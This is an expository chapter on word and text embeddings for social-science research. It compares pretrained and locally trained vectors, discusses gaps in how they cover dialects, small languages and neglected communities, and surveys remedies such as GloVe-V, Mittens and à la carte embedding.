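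Downloading an embedding doesn't remove the need to choose a corpus, either. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) presents a tool for comparing embeddings and tries it on two GloVe releases. *Galaxy* relates to space in the vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire, but to Samsung's phones in those trained on Twitter. The first set would probably suit formal customer reviews, and the second might suit casual, slangy ones.

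Saving computing time is the weakest of these arguments. Spirling and Rodriguez's largest local model took just over three hours to train on eight processor cores. They write that training time is probably not in itself a reason to use pretrained vectors, at least for a medium-sized corpus. Repeating the training 20 times takes longer, but the work of collecting and cleaning text, choosing settings and checking the results is usually the greater burden. For a team without programming experience, that work may be the deciding reason to use a pretrained embedding.

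### How far the political test reaches

Members of Congress speak standard English about subjects that newspapers cover every day. GloVe's training text included newswire and Wikipedia articles from much the same period, so it probably covered many of the same debates. Good results on congressional speech are therefore weak evidence that pretrained embeddings will work for a patients' forum, a dialect or a small island's newsletter. Spirling and Rodriguez recognise that the training text needs to be similar to the text being studied, and say that local training may make sense for a highly specific corpus, such as one in Old English. They stress that researchers who choose pretrained vectors "need be conscious and transparent regarding the implied assumptions".

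They also cite a study of tweets as a mixed case. Vectors trained on Twitter helped a program recognise positive and negative tweets better than vectors trained on Google News did, but vectors trained on both did best. General text can therefore be a useful supplement to specialised text even when it can't adequately replace it.

The main comparison also does not penalise GloVe for words it lacks, because the correlations include only words with vectors in both GloVe and the local models. If islanders' speeches were full of *tarrick* and GloVe had no vector for it, the test would drop the word and compare the embeddings on the rest. An appendix counts shared neighbours without this restriction, but its ten prompts are all common words that any English news corpus contains.

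A harder problem is that the judges did not know how Congress uses these words. They chose the word that seemed to fit better. Such a test can therefore favor an embedding that reproduces ordinary associations over one that accurately captures unusual local usage.

Antoniak and Mimno's talk on their study shows what could be lost. They trained GloVe on three collections and looked up *marijuana*. Its neighbours included *testing*, *steroid* and *suspensions* in the sports pages, *tobacco* and *caffeine* on a Reddit science forum, and *heroin*, *kilograms* and *distribute* in the opinions of the Fourth Circuit court. A crowd judge might well reject *suspensions* as a poor match for *marijuana*, but a researcher studying drugs in sport would hope to find it. Some of these neighbours may be noise. Researchers can test for that by repeating the training, but not by asking people to vote on which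 word looks more natural.

Crowd judges may also share the majority's associations, which was a limitation of Kozlowski and colleagues' survey too. Spirling and Rodriguez point out that associations probably vary with people's backgrounds and politics, and that social scientists want to study these differences. For *welfare* or *justice*, a list that most judges find natural could still look wrong to people who depend on welfare or have been in prison.

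An average over ten prompts can also hide a serious failure. If an embedding scores 0.93 on nine words and 0.23 on the tenth, its average is 0.86, the same as GloVe's, and its standard deviation is 0.22, close to the 0.23 that Spirling and Rodriguez report. Their charts show each word's result, so readers can check these ten prompts, but someone who adopts the pretrained embedding by default will use it for thousands of other words. Similarly, the Chinese headline classifiers had nearly equal accuracy but made different mistakes.

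The researchers checked one pair of groups by training separate models on Republican and Democratic speeches. They found no significant difference in how closely the pretrained vectors agreed with each model. This is good evidence against a partisan tilt in the vectors, at least for these speeches. But journalists quote both parties constantly, so the result does not extend to a group they seldom quote.

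### A biased corpus can suit the question

Some critics argue for local training even with little text. *Mixed Membership Word Embeddings for Computational Social Science* (2017) proposes a method for small collections, partly so that researchers can train on the most relevant texts and avoid the prejudices in large general ones. For example, it compares the neighbours of *learning* in Google News with those in papers from a machine-learning conference. The news sense of the word is a distraction for someone who studies those papers.

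A corpus dominated by mainstream writing is the right one for studying mainstream culture. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* used word similarities from a corpus of more than 630 billion English words to study the concept of a person. It found that words for people in general were more similar to words for men than to words for women. This finding describes widely shared habits of language, and a corpus that represented every community equally would have measured something else. The imbalance leads to an error only if the researcher attributes the habit to people whose writing is missing from the corpus.

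Local text also has gaps. The Ninth Circuit's opinions are local text for a study of that court, but pregnant prisoners appear in them as judges describe them, and women whose cases never reached an appeal do not appear at all. Vectors trained on Caribbean newspapers suited the period but still reflected the perspective of the white Europeans who wrote and paid for the text. Careful training on text about a community does not make up for a lack of text by its members.

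Local training does make these gaps easier to find, because the researcher has the corpus and can often see who wrote each document, or remove one author's documents and see what changes.

### Which claims hold up

The instability argument is sound for anyone who would otherwise train a single model on a small collection and report its nearest neighbours. It is much weaker for a researcher who trains repeatedly and reports the variation. The quality argument is sound for common words in modern standard English. For these words, a good general embedding can match people's expectations better than a model trained on hundreds of millions of local words, and a system with a modest number of labelled examples may gain a lot from it.

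Critics are right that none of this justifies reuse for every group or every question. Their assumption that local vectors must be less biased is weaker, because a local corpus can exclude the same people. Their strongest point is that the tests did not target people the training text neglects. Spirling and Rodriguez did not use prompts from a vocabulary that GloVe barely covers or choose judges from a community that its corpus neglects, and the Swedish study compared the country's two main rivals for prime minister.

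Spirling and Rodriguez's method could fill this gap, and they encourage others to try different prompts. A researcher could take prompts from a community's own speech, ask its members to write and judge the lists, and count every word without a vector as a failure.

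## Do larger and newer models remove the problem?

GloVe has no vector for *tarrick*, the islanders' word for a shared fishing boat, but a contextual model such as BERT always produces one. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 whole words and fragments, and its software splits any other word into pieces from that vocabulary. *Andorra* becomes *And-* and *-orra*, and *tarrick* might become *tar-* and *-rick*. fastText also uses fragments, but BERT adjusts each piece's vector to fit the words around it. In a complaint about storm damage in a harbour, *tarrick* gets a vector that suits something a storm could damage there.

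Strictly speaking, no word is missing any more, but the vectors still come from text that covers some groups of people less than others. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Later developers have added huge numbers of web pages, but African American Language, for example, is very scarce in them. Newer models have closed some of the resulting gaps, and those that remain depend more on what the training text covers than on how large the model is.

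### Country names in BERT

A word gets its own entry in BERT's vocabulary mainly by being common in the training text. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, checked which place names had their own entries. Among cities with a one-word name and more than 100,000 people, 53 of Britain's 64 did, but only one of Nigeria's 89 (Lagos). Country names were more likely to have an entry, with 134 of the 159 one-word names included. Rarer country names tended to be split into more pieces, and how often a name appeared correlated with the country's GDP at 0.82.

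Splitting a name also changes its vector, and a routine choice of method can determine whether split names are more or less alike than whole ones. If a program averages the vectors of the pieces, the split names are more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.668 against 0.628 for whole names. If it keeps only the first piece, they are less alike (0.589 against 0.625).

To exclude the effect of splitting, Zhou and colleagues compared the 134 whole names with one another. Haiti had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21. Frequency explained only 8 percent of the variation in how similar a country was to the others, so these two examples overstate the effect. The figure was 9 percent when every name appeared in the same 20 sentences, such as "My friend is from" followed by the country. Using the same sentences rules out differences in the test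 material, but the training text may still describe Haiti in less varied ways than France. The counts also depend on the set-up, as Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) had counted 12 countries for France in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*.

The 2022 study also took 100 Wikipedia sentences about each of the 134 countries, hid the country's name and had BERT predict it. BERT recovered 42 percent of the frequent names and 26 percent of the rare ones. The paper's table gives the same two figures for the richest and poorest quarters of countries, so the groups may have been based on income rather than name frequency.

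| Countries by GDP | BERT | Multilingual BERT | RoBERTa | BERT after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 26% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Third quarter | 32% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Richest quarter | 42% | 29% | 39% | 38% |

Some of the gap comes from the design of the test, in which every country was the right answer equally often. Favouring common names works well on ordinary text, where they are usually the right answer. But BERT sometimes favoured them even when the sentence indicated a different country. For example, it predicted China, India and Brazil as the poorest country in the world.

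The other columns show attempts to close the gap. Multilingual BERT adds Wikipedia articles in 104 other languages, and RoBERTa's developers used over 160 gigabytes more text, but both still did much better on rich countries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra articles have the same imbalance, since the next-largest Wikipedias are in German, French and Polish.

For the last column, they picked 20 of the 134 countries at random and trained BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each. Accuracy rose by 13 points for those countries and fell by 3 for the others. The 20 countries' share of all guesses also rose, from 18 to 44 percent, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing those names more often, not from making better use of the sentences.

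### How much a rare word takes from its sentence

In a contextual model, a word's vectors form a cloud instead of a single point. Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that common words had larger clouds in BERT. The cloud radius was about 15 percent smaller for African country names than for North American ones, and 13 percent smaller when all the names appeared in identical sentences.

The size of the clouds affects similarity scores. The researchers converted BERT's cosine similarities to a 0-to-10 scale and compared them with people's ratings of the same words in the same sentences. BERT gave *alcohol* and *chemistry*, which have small clouds, a score of 5.8, but people rated them 3.6. It gave *eliminate* and *out*, which have large clouds, a score of 0.8, but people rated them 4.4.

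BERT tends to understate the similarity of common words, whereas static vectors exaggerated it in the shuffled-text experiments. Word frequency correlated only weakly with the error, at 0.10 to 0.20.

Rare words may have smaller clouds because their vectors carry less information about the surrounding sentence. Zhou and colleagues put 500 words into the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's vector. The classifier was wrong 4.5 percent of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 uses in the training text, and less than 0.07 percent of the time for words with more than 100,000. So the vectors of rare words do reflect context, though slightly less reliably. The test doesn't show how well this holds for a word like *tarrick* that never appeared in BERT's training text.

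### From word vectors to text embeddings

Since BERT, search systems, and chatbots that look up documents before answering, have increasingly turned to text-embedding models, which represent a whole sentence or page as one vector. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe a typical method. They start from a large language model, average its vectors for all the pieces of a text, and train it further on matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For a query q and its matching passage p⁺, training reduces

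loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum covers the matching passage and a set of other passages, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is only one other passage. If both passages have a similarity of 0.8 to the query, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the other passage's similarity drops to 0.6, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. A community's language can be scarce in the text that trained the original model, in the matched pairs, or in both.

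### Coverage matters more than size

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such models, with more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Its contributors included native speakers. Uemura and colleagues built their African tests as a regional extension of it. The table compares a model that has 560 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with two that have about 7 billion. Each score is an average over types of task, out of 100. The tests differ between columns, so only scores within a column are comparable.

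| Model | Parameters | All languages | Europe | India | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 (large, instruct) | 0.56 billion | 62.1 | 62.3 | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| GritLM | 7 billion | 60.1 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 51.8 |
| E5 Mistral | 7 billion | 59.9 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

The three models score nearly the same on European languages, but the small model scores 13 points higher than the others on Indian languages and more than 9 points higher on African ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is probably because the small model builds on a language model for 100 languages, whereas the other two build on Mistral 7B, whose training text was mostly English.

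Size helps when other things are similar. In the African tests, the three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored 43.7, 48.2 and 50.5 in order of size. But the largest still trailed multilingual E5 by almost 11 points.

A modest amount of suitable text can help too. Uemura and colleagues further trained multilingual E5 on about 60,000 examples, using machine translations into nine African languages. Its average score over all 59 languages rose from 61.3 to 62.4, slightly above the 60.6 for Google's gemini-embedding-001. The gain was small but extended beyond the nine languages.

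Newer general models have also improved. Shanbhogue and colleagues report that Gemini Embedding 2 scored 69.9 on the multilingual benchmark, up from 68.4 for its predecessor, and 85.4 at matching sentences with their translations, up from 79.3. The second result is better evidence about small languages, because most of the benchmark's tasks are in well-resourced languages, and translation matching is one of the few task types that cover small languages well. Smaller models are improving too. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) report in *EmbeddingGemma 2* better multilingual results than the first EmbeddingGemma, with fewer parameters devoted to text.

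A high leaderboard rank is weaker evidence of how well a model handles any one language. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that model rankings depend heavily on how the scores are combined. The first EmbeddingGemma, for example, averaged 29.1 on nine widely spoken African languages, while multilingual E5 averaged 62.0.

### Small languages and their dialects

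*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests finer distinctions in more than 275 languages. Its software changes one element of an English sentence, for instance from "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". A model passes if it places a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would score 50 percent.

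Models did better in languages with more text in CC-100, a large web corpus (rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 on two sets of sentences), and worse in languages whose text splits into more pieces. For one model whose developers published its training data figures, the number of matched pairs in a language predicted its score better (0.62 to 0.68) than the amount of general training text did (0.34 to 0.55). Scarce text may not be the only cause, since a language with long, complex words may also split into more pieces.

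The researchers looked most closely at Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, five traditional written varieties and a common standard. Multilingual E5 scored 81 percent in the standard form and 78 percent in Sutsilvan, a variety with about 1,000 speakers, far better than guessing. But most models scored 10 to 20 percent lower on Romansh than their average across languages, and scores generally fell with the number of speakers.

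Larger models did not score highest here either. LaBSE, a small model from Google, averaged 88 percent across the three sets of sentences, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding averaged 80. However, the test suits LaBSE because its developers trained it to match translations. It ranked only eighth of 12 models on the broader multilingual benchmark.

### Dialects of English

On one measure, the gap between standard English and its dialects is now small. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used the first EmbeddingGemma to compare tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English. The similarity between a tweet and its rewrite averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Yang also tested texts that a program had converted from standard English into five dialects, including Appalachian and Singaporean English. Their similarity to the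 originals was above 0.98, higher than for translations or misspelt copies.

This suggests that a search in standard English should often find a relevant post in dialect. But the test is lenient, since a rule-based conversion may change only a few words, and even swapping letters at random left the tweets' similarity at 0.956, higher than the dialect pairs' 0.92. The comparison also did not rank competing documents, so a standard-English page on a slightly different subject could still rank above the relevant post in dialect.

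The gap remains in language models that answer questions. Yang found that every family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when the question was in African American English. In a comparison of nine smaller models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while misspellings and translations lowered it by 1.2 points at most. The software that splits words into pieces also used about 0.07 more pieces per word for the dialect, but it used fewer for Indian and Singaporean English than for standard English.

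Prejudice against dialect speakers also persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports negative associations with African American English in at least nine of ten language models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports more bias against dialect text than against text with random errors. Neither result directly shows how a text-embedding model would treat these speakers.

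### Finding people and places that few texts mention

None of these newer studies repeats the country test on a current embedding model, so it is unclear whether Haiti is still less distinct than France. But several tested how well software finds obscure people, places and things.

Keyword search, an older technology, has an advantage with rare names because it looks for the words in the query and gives rare ones more weight. A rare surname is therefore easy to find if the spelling matches. *RPDR* (2026) reports that keyword search beat every standard embedding model on questions about the most obscure subjects, while the embedding models did better on the rest. After further training on examples about obscure subjects, an embedding model overtook keyword search and was 11.9 percent better at getting the right passage into the first ten results.

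Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, ran a broader check with entries from Wikidata. They searched for each entry among 800 candidates, using related entries as queries (for example, "Romanesque architecture" to find a particular church). Contriever, a standard embedding model for search, ranked the right entry in the top 50 only about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. Other models did considerably better. In a separate set of search tests, adding background text from Wikipedia to the documents improved the results of all eight models. The study is only indirect evidence about neglected groups, because an entry can be hard to find this way even if many people write about it.

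*Think Before You Link* (2026) ties the problem more closely to obscurity. It tested how well models match a name in a text to the right Wikipedia entry. Accuracy fell more sharply for names with sparse Wikidata records and few Wikipedia editions than page-view counts would suggest. Letting an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model search Wikipedia raised its accuracy by 3.8 percent overall and by 18.8 percent for names with sparse records. Failed searches caused 72 percent of the errors that remained in the study's system.

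Looking things up can therefore fill some gaps in the training text, but only if somebody has put the information where the software can search for it. It would not help with *tarrick*, because the islanders' newsletter is still not online.

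## What can be done instead, and what does it cost?

Search software cannot find the islanders' newsletter until somebody puts it online, but many researchers already have text that the large corpora lack. A historian might have two million words from a Black weekly newspaper of the 1850s and want to know what its writers meant by *freedom*. White abolitionists thought of freedom mainly as legal emancipation, and scholars have long argued that Black Americans widened the idea to include social, economic and educational justice (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021, *Abolitionist Networks*). In this invented newspaper, *freedom* appears 600 times, and *elevation*, which its writers use for the advancement of Black people, appears 80 times.

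A downloaded embedding reflects neither usage. The historian can respond in several ways, from running checks that take an afternoon to turning scans into clean text, which can take months.

### Checking the file first

The quickest check is coverage. The historian counts every word in the newspaper and looks up which ones have a vector in the file. She should also read the list of missing words, starting with the most frequent, because the overall share can be misleading. If 98 percent of the running text has vectors, the other 2 percent is still 40,000 words, and many may be surnames or the names of churches and local societies.

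Measuring coverage does not reveal words whose vectors reflect the wrong meaning. Any large English file has a vector for *elevation*, but if it was trained on Wikipedia and newswire, that vector probably lies near those for *altitude* and *feet*. Someone who knows the newspaper would notice this within seconds of seeing the word's nearest neighbours. Blankenship, Connell and Dombrowski (2024), whose online lesson teaches historians to use word2vec, suggest choosing pairs of words that should be close in a particular corpus, such as *cream* and *milk* in old recipes, and testing whether they are. For the newspaper, one pair might be *elevation* and *education*.

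They also advise going back to the texts whenever two words are close in the model. In a collection of letters, *friend* may lie near *warmly* only because both appear in set phrases. They call validating such models an unsolved problem, especially for historical text. A bad list of neighbours is a good reason to reject a file, but a file that gives good lists for a dozen words may still give a bad one for the next.

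Publishers could make these checks easier by releasing word counts. The training program already has to count the words, so this would take almost no extra work, and users could see which vectors were learned from only 20 uses of a word.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed documenting datasets more fully with data statements. A data statement explains why the collectors chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts are in, and when, where and for whom people produced them. It also gives the age, gender, race, native language and social class of the writers or speakers and of anyone who labelled the data. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing one takes two to three hours once the facts are gathered, though gathering them can take much longer. Papers that reuse the data would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

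Papers often leave out even basic facts. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two computational linguistics conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, in which 33 to 81 percent of papers did not name the language they studied, though it always appeared to be English.

They illustrate the benefit with an invented hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, which adopts American software for detecting disease outbreaks from tweets. The software performs badly because its language detector, trained on edited British and American English, discards most local tweets as not English. If the detector had come with a data statement, the hospital's engineers could have seen the mismatch and asked for a different detector.

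A data statement does not change any vectors. For text from the web, it may be impossible to find out who wrote it, although an explicit "unknown" is still informative. Bender and Friedman also imagine that if conferences made strict statements compulsory, researchers from poorly represented regions might have papers rejected. Others might keep reusing the same few data sets, because they could copy an existing statement instead of writing one for a new data set.

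### Putting a margin of error on each vector

Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, provide the margin of error that an ordinary embedding file lacks. Their method, GloVe-V, treats the neighbours' vectors and the constants as fixed once GloVe has finished training. Finding the vector for a single word is then a regression. Each distinct neighbour supplies one observation, the logarithm of its count, and the numbers in the word's vector are the unknowns. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression gives

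Vᵢ = σᵢ² · ( Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · w̃ⱼ w̃ⱼᵀ )⁻¹

Vᵢ holds the variances and covariances of the numbers in word i's vector. σᵢ² measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the word's counts, and f, Xᵢⱼ and w̃ⱼ mean the same as in GloVe's formula. More neighbours and higher counts make the sum in the brackets larger, which makes the uncertainty smaller.

Vallebueno and colleagues tried this on twentieth-century texts from the Corpus of Historical American English. When they ranked health-care jobs by closeness to *doctor*, they could not statistically distinguish the top three, which an ordinary list of neighbours would have shown in a definite order.

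They also measured how much closer Asian surnames lay than white surnames to words for outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. Researchers often drop rare surnames because their vectors are unreliable, but doing so here would have exaggerated the bias. The most frequent surnames showed the most bias, probably because some belonged to famous figures such as Mao. Calculating margins of error allowed the team to keep the rare names. When they measured each decade separately, they found no significant trend, and they recommend using the same method to test the century-long trends that Garg and colleagues reported. Those trends may still be real, because Garg and colleagues used different vectors.

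The historian cannot apply GloVe-V to Stanford's 2014 files because they contain only the vectors, and the calculation also needs the table of co-occurrence counts. She could apply it to GloVe vectors trained on her newspaper, but only for words that have more distinct neighbours than their vectors have numbers. In a New York Times collection, 36 percent of words met this condition with 300 numbers per vector, and 96 percent with 50. If the program counts eight words on each side, a surname that appears 20 times in her newspaper has 320 neighbouring words. Many of these are repeats of words such as *the* and *of*, which leaves fewer than 300 distinct neighbours, so she would need the shorter vectors.

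GloVe-V measures only the uncertainty that comes from scarce co-occurrences. If the vector for the island *Orrin* were learned from 50,000 mentions in reports of smuggling trials, it would have a very narrow margin of error but would still misrepresent the island.

### Switching to newer vectors

The 2024 GloVe vectors are as easy to download as the 2014 ones. The new Wikipedia and Gigaword set covers many words that the old one lacks, such as *covid*, *nonbinary* and *latinx*. Carlson and colleagues compared the two generations by training a program to find names in over 1,000 English news articles from 2023. The articles came from 47 countries, none from American outlets. The table gives the program's scores out of 100, along with each set's correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353, the word-similarity test.

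| Numbers per vector | Names, 2014 | Names, 2024 | Similarity, 2014 | Similarity, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 0.448 | 0.431 |
| 100 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 0.477 | 0.455 |
| 200 | 84.4 | 85.7 | 0.515 | 0.480 |
| 300 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 0.544 | 0.486 |

The newer vectors were always better at finding names, but the gain at 300 numbers is too small to mean much. Longer vectors usually help, yet the 2014 score drops by almost a point between 100 and 200 numbers, so differences of this size may be noise. The 2.5-point gain at 50 numbers is more convincing. In one sentence, the program with the 2014 vectors labelled *Bolsonaro* as a place, while the one with the 2024 vectors correctly labelled it as a person.

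The set trained on Dolma did best at finding names, with 86.2, but scored only 0.470 on similarity. On another similarity test, its ten largest errors all came from placing words with opposed meanings, such as *agree* and *argue*, too close together. Carlson and colleagues found that the new Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors handled near-synonyms well but underrated looser connections, such as the one between *plane* and *car*. Developers who want to recognise current names have a good reason to switch, but people who study associations have less.

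The text is also older than the year 2024 suggests. About three quarters of the new Wikipedia and Gigaword corpus is Gigaword newswire from 1994 to 2010, because the team included it twice to offset Wikipedia's growth. Nearly a third of the Dolma set's text comes from Reddit, which helps with slang but brings in the vocabulary of Reddit's users in particular.

Newer vectors suit the historian less well than older ones. Old books from Project Gutenberg make up only about 1 percent of the text the Dolma set was trained on. HistWords has vectors for the 1850s, but they were trained on books, and a Black weekly may have used *elevation* quite differently from most authors of the time.

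### Adapting vectors to local text

Dingwall and Potts (2018), in *Mittens*, offer a compromise between downloading and local training. Their program trains GloVe on local text but penalises each word for moving away from its downloaded position. It minimises

J_Mittens = J + μ · Σᵢ |ŵᵢ − rᵢ|²

J is GloVe's usual error on the local text, rᵢ is the downloaded vector for word i, and ŵᵢ is the new one. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting μ to zero gives ordinary local training, and with a very large μ the vectors hardly move from their downloaded values. The penalty doesn't apply to words without a downloaded vector, so the local text alone determines their vectors.

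Dingwall and Potts tested the method on film reviews and on 100,000 sets of doctors' notes. In the first test, a classifier sorted reviews into positive and negative. In the others, it used the words in two concepts' names to predict whether the concepts were linked in SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Downloaded GloVe | Local training | Mittens |
|---|---|---|---|
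| Film reviews | 72.2 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Medical disorders | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| Medical procedures | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Medical findings | 80.7 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Organisms | 74.1 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Substances | 77.6 | 73.4 | 76.5 |

For film reviews, most of the improvement came from using local text, and combining the two sources added one more point. For disorders and substances, the downloaded vectors did best without adaptation. The doctors' notes were more colloquial than the terminology, so they suited the task poorly even though they came from the right profession. Researchers still use the method. *LGDE* (2024), for instance, adapts GloVe vectors to expand keyword lists.

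The historian would have trouble with rare words. Dingwall and Potts dropped every word that appeared fewer than 300 times in the reviews, which left 3,133 words. The same rule would keep *freedom* but remove *elevation*, which she has only 80 uses of. She could lower the limit, but 80 uses may not outweigh the penalty for changing the pretrained vector, so *elevation* might stay close to *altitude*. Fredén and colleagues had a similar problem in Sweden, where the standard amount of further training barely changed the vectors.

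### Inferring a vector from a few sentences

Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018), in *A La Carte Embedding*, leave the downloaded vectors as they are and calculate a new one only for the word under study. Their program finds each passage that contains the word, averages the downloaded vectors of the surrounding words to get u, and multiplies the result by a square table of numbers, A:

v = A · u

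The average alone works poorly because words such as *the* and *of* dominate it, and A reduces their influence. To find A, the program calculates u for words that already have good vectors and looks for the table that best turns these averages back into the known vectors. It minimises

Σ_w α(n_w) · |v_w − A · u_w|²

where n_w is how often word w appears in the large corpus, and α gives frequent words at least as much weight as rare ones. The program does this once and can then produce a vector for any word almost instantly.

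*Embedding Regression* (Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart, 2023) gives an example with three numbers per vector. A politician's memoir uses *bill* twice, once for a law and once for the cost of wine at a restaurant. The vectors for the words around the first use average (0.12, 0.50, 0.40), which the matrix A turns into (3.22, 3.42, 2.73), close to the vector for *legislation*. The vectors for the words around the second use average (0.35, −0.38, −0.24), which A turns into (−1.91, −1.58, −0.62), close to the vector for *dollars*.

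À la carte embedding can work with very little text. Khodak and colleagues hid the vectors of 300 words and tried to reconstruct each one from a single definition. They ranked the whole vocabulary, more than 250,000 words, by closeness to the reconstruction. The hidden vector typically ranked about 166th, compared with about 111,000th when they used ordinary word2vec training. In a separate test, with up to 128 sentences for each rare word, à la carte embedding beat other quick methods, but retraining word2vec on the whole corpus with the new sentences included gave better vectors.

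Rodriguez and colleagues use these vectors to compare groups. Suppose the historian also has a white-edited abolitionist newspaper from the same years. The program gives every use of *freedom* its own vector and fits

vector = β₀ + β₁ · x + error

where x is 1 for the Black weekly and 0 for the other paper. Then β₀ is the average vector in the white-edited paper, β₀ + β₁ is the average in the Black weekly, and the length of β₁ shows how much they differ. To test whether the difference could be chance, the program shuffles the newspaper labels 100 times and counts how often the length exceeds the real one. Because a length cannot be negative, random variation inflates it in small samples, and the researchers' free software now includes a correction.

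The method placed Republicans' use of *immigration* in speeches in Congress near *enforce* and *laws*, and Democrats' near *reform* and *overhaul*. Rodriguez and colleagues also repeated a study of *equality* in New York Times headlines and summaries since 1855. Their method ran in milliseconds, compared with about five hours when they ran the original, and followed the trends in hand-labelled articles about as well, although four of the five comparison words had five or fewer uses in the earliest period.

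All this depends on Khodak and colleagues' assumption that the same process produced the new passages and the large corpus. The downloaded vectors of the surrounding words also stay fixed. If the newspaper discusses *elevation* alongside *colored*, *moral* and *improvement*, the vectors for those three words still reflect how Wikipedia and the news agencies use them. The program can detect that *elevation* appears with words that don't usually surround it, but it gets the meaning of *elevation* wrong if those words have also changed their meaning.

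Rodriguez and colleagues consider such changes a minor concern for texts from about the past 100 years, but the historian's newspaper is much older. Their results for *equality* are somewhat reassuring about the 1850s, but only for the New York Times. The historian could reduce the problem by starting from vectors trained on other newspapers of the period, if she can collect enough of them.

### Training on the newspaper itself

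Two million words is close to the size of the smallest full collection that Antoniak and Mimno tested, which was 3,666 New York Times music articles with about 2.6 million words. Only 9,762 distinct words appeared at least 20 times in that collection, and the historian's will probably have somewhat fewer.

She would first divide the newspaper into articles and remove reprints, then train about 20 models on bootstrap samples of the articles and report the average and range of each similarity. Antoniak and Mimno found that resampling whole documents makes the results vary more than resampling sentences does, because a word may be common in one article and absent from the rest. Resampling whole articles therefore shows more accurately how much a finding depends on a few of them.

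Resampling shows whether a result depends on particular articles, while GloVe-V shows whether words co-occur often enough to determine a vector. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that a rare word used the same way in many articles can look stable under resampling even though its vector fits the co-occurrence counts poorly.

Blankenship and colleagues say that a corpus has no fixed minimum size. Their lesson uses only 1,000 recipes, which works because nineteenth-century recipes are so alike. But they advise against enlarging a collection with another genre, such as adding novels to poems, unless the research question changes too.

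The historian would spend most of their time correcting the scans, separating articles from advertisements and deciding whether to standardise the spelling. Alabi and colleagues trained Yorùbá and Twi vectors on carefully chosen text, and their results show how much this kind of effort can improve vectors.

Pooling several newspapers is another way to get more text while still capturing the differences between them. Soni and colleagues trained a model on ten newspapers from 1827 to 1865, including several from the Black press, with word vectors that vary by newspaper and over time. They looked for words whose meaning had changed and checked which papers adopted the new usage first. Two papers edited by women led many of the changes: the *Provincial Freeman*, an abolitionist paper with a Black editor, and *The Lily*, a women's suffrage paper with a white one. But if a new usage began in a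 paper with no surviving copies, it would appear to have begun in one of the papers that survive.

The historian could reasonably use resampled local models for *freedom* and an embedding regression to compare the two newspapers. For *elevation* she should read all 80 passages, which would take an hour or two, and she would learn more from them than from any vector. She could even read the 600 uses of *freedom* in a few days. An embedding is more useful if she wants to compare thousands of words, or to show that she did not pick only the passages that suited her argument.

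### When people would rather be left out

These remedies treat missing text as a fault, but the people left out may not want to be included. Vectors that handle a dialect well can improve both a hospital's disease warnings and software that monitors what the dialect's speakers post. In Bender and Friedman's scenario, nobody asks the people of Abuja whether the hospital may read their tweets.

Small groups also have less privacy. If a corpus has nine contributors, a data statement that lists their ages, genders and native languages may identify every one of them. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking contributors for permission. The vectors can also reveal private information. If a surname appears only in reports of one divorce, *divorce* may well be among its nearest neighbours. Raising the minimum count would protect that family, but it would also remove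 other rare surnames and make the community harder to study.

Collecting more text can also reinforce a caricature of a dialect. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from native speakers. Adding more text of that kind would raise the dialect's share of the corpus and give its words more stable vectors, but those vectors would still largely reflect how other people imitate the dialect.

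Some communities have asked for control over their data, which inclusion alone does not give them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech-recognition tools from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and its licence requires that use of the data benefit Māori. Other groups may want different terms, and members of the same community may disagree.

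Consent matters much more for a developer who wants to collect posts by living people than for the historian, whose writers published their work to be read and died long ago. But even if the developer leaves those living people out, the software may still sort their complaints or rank their job applications.
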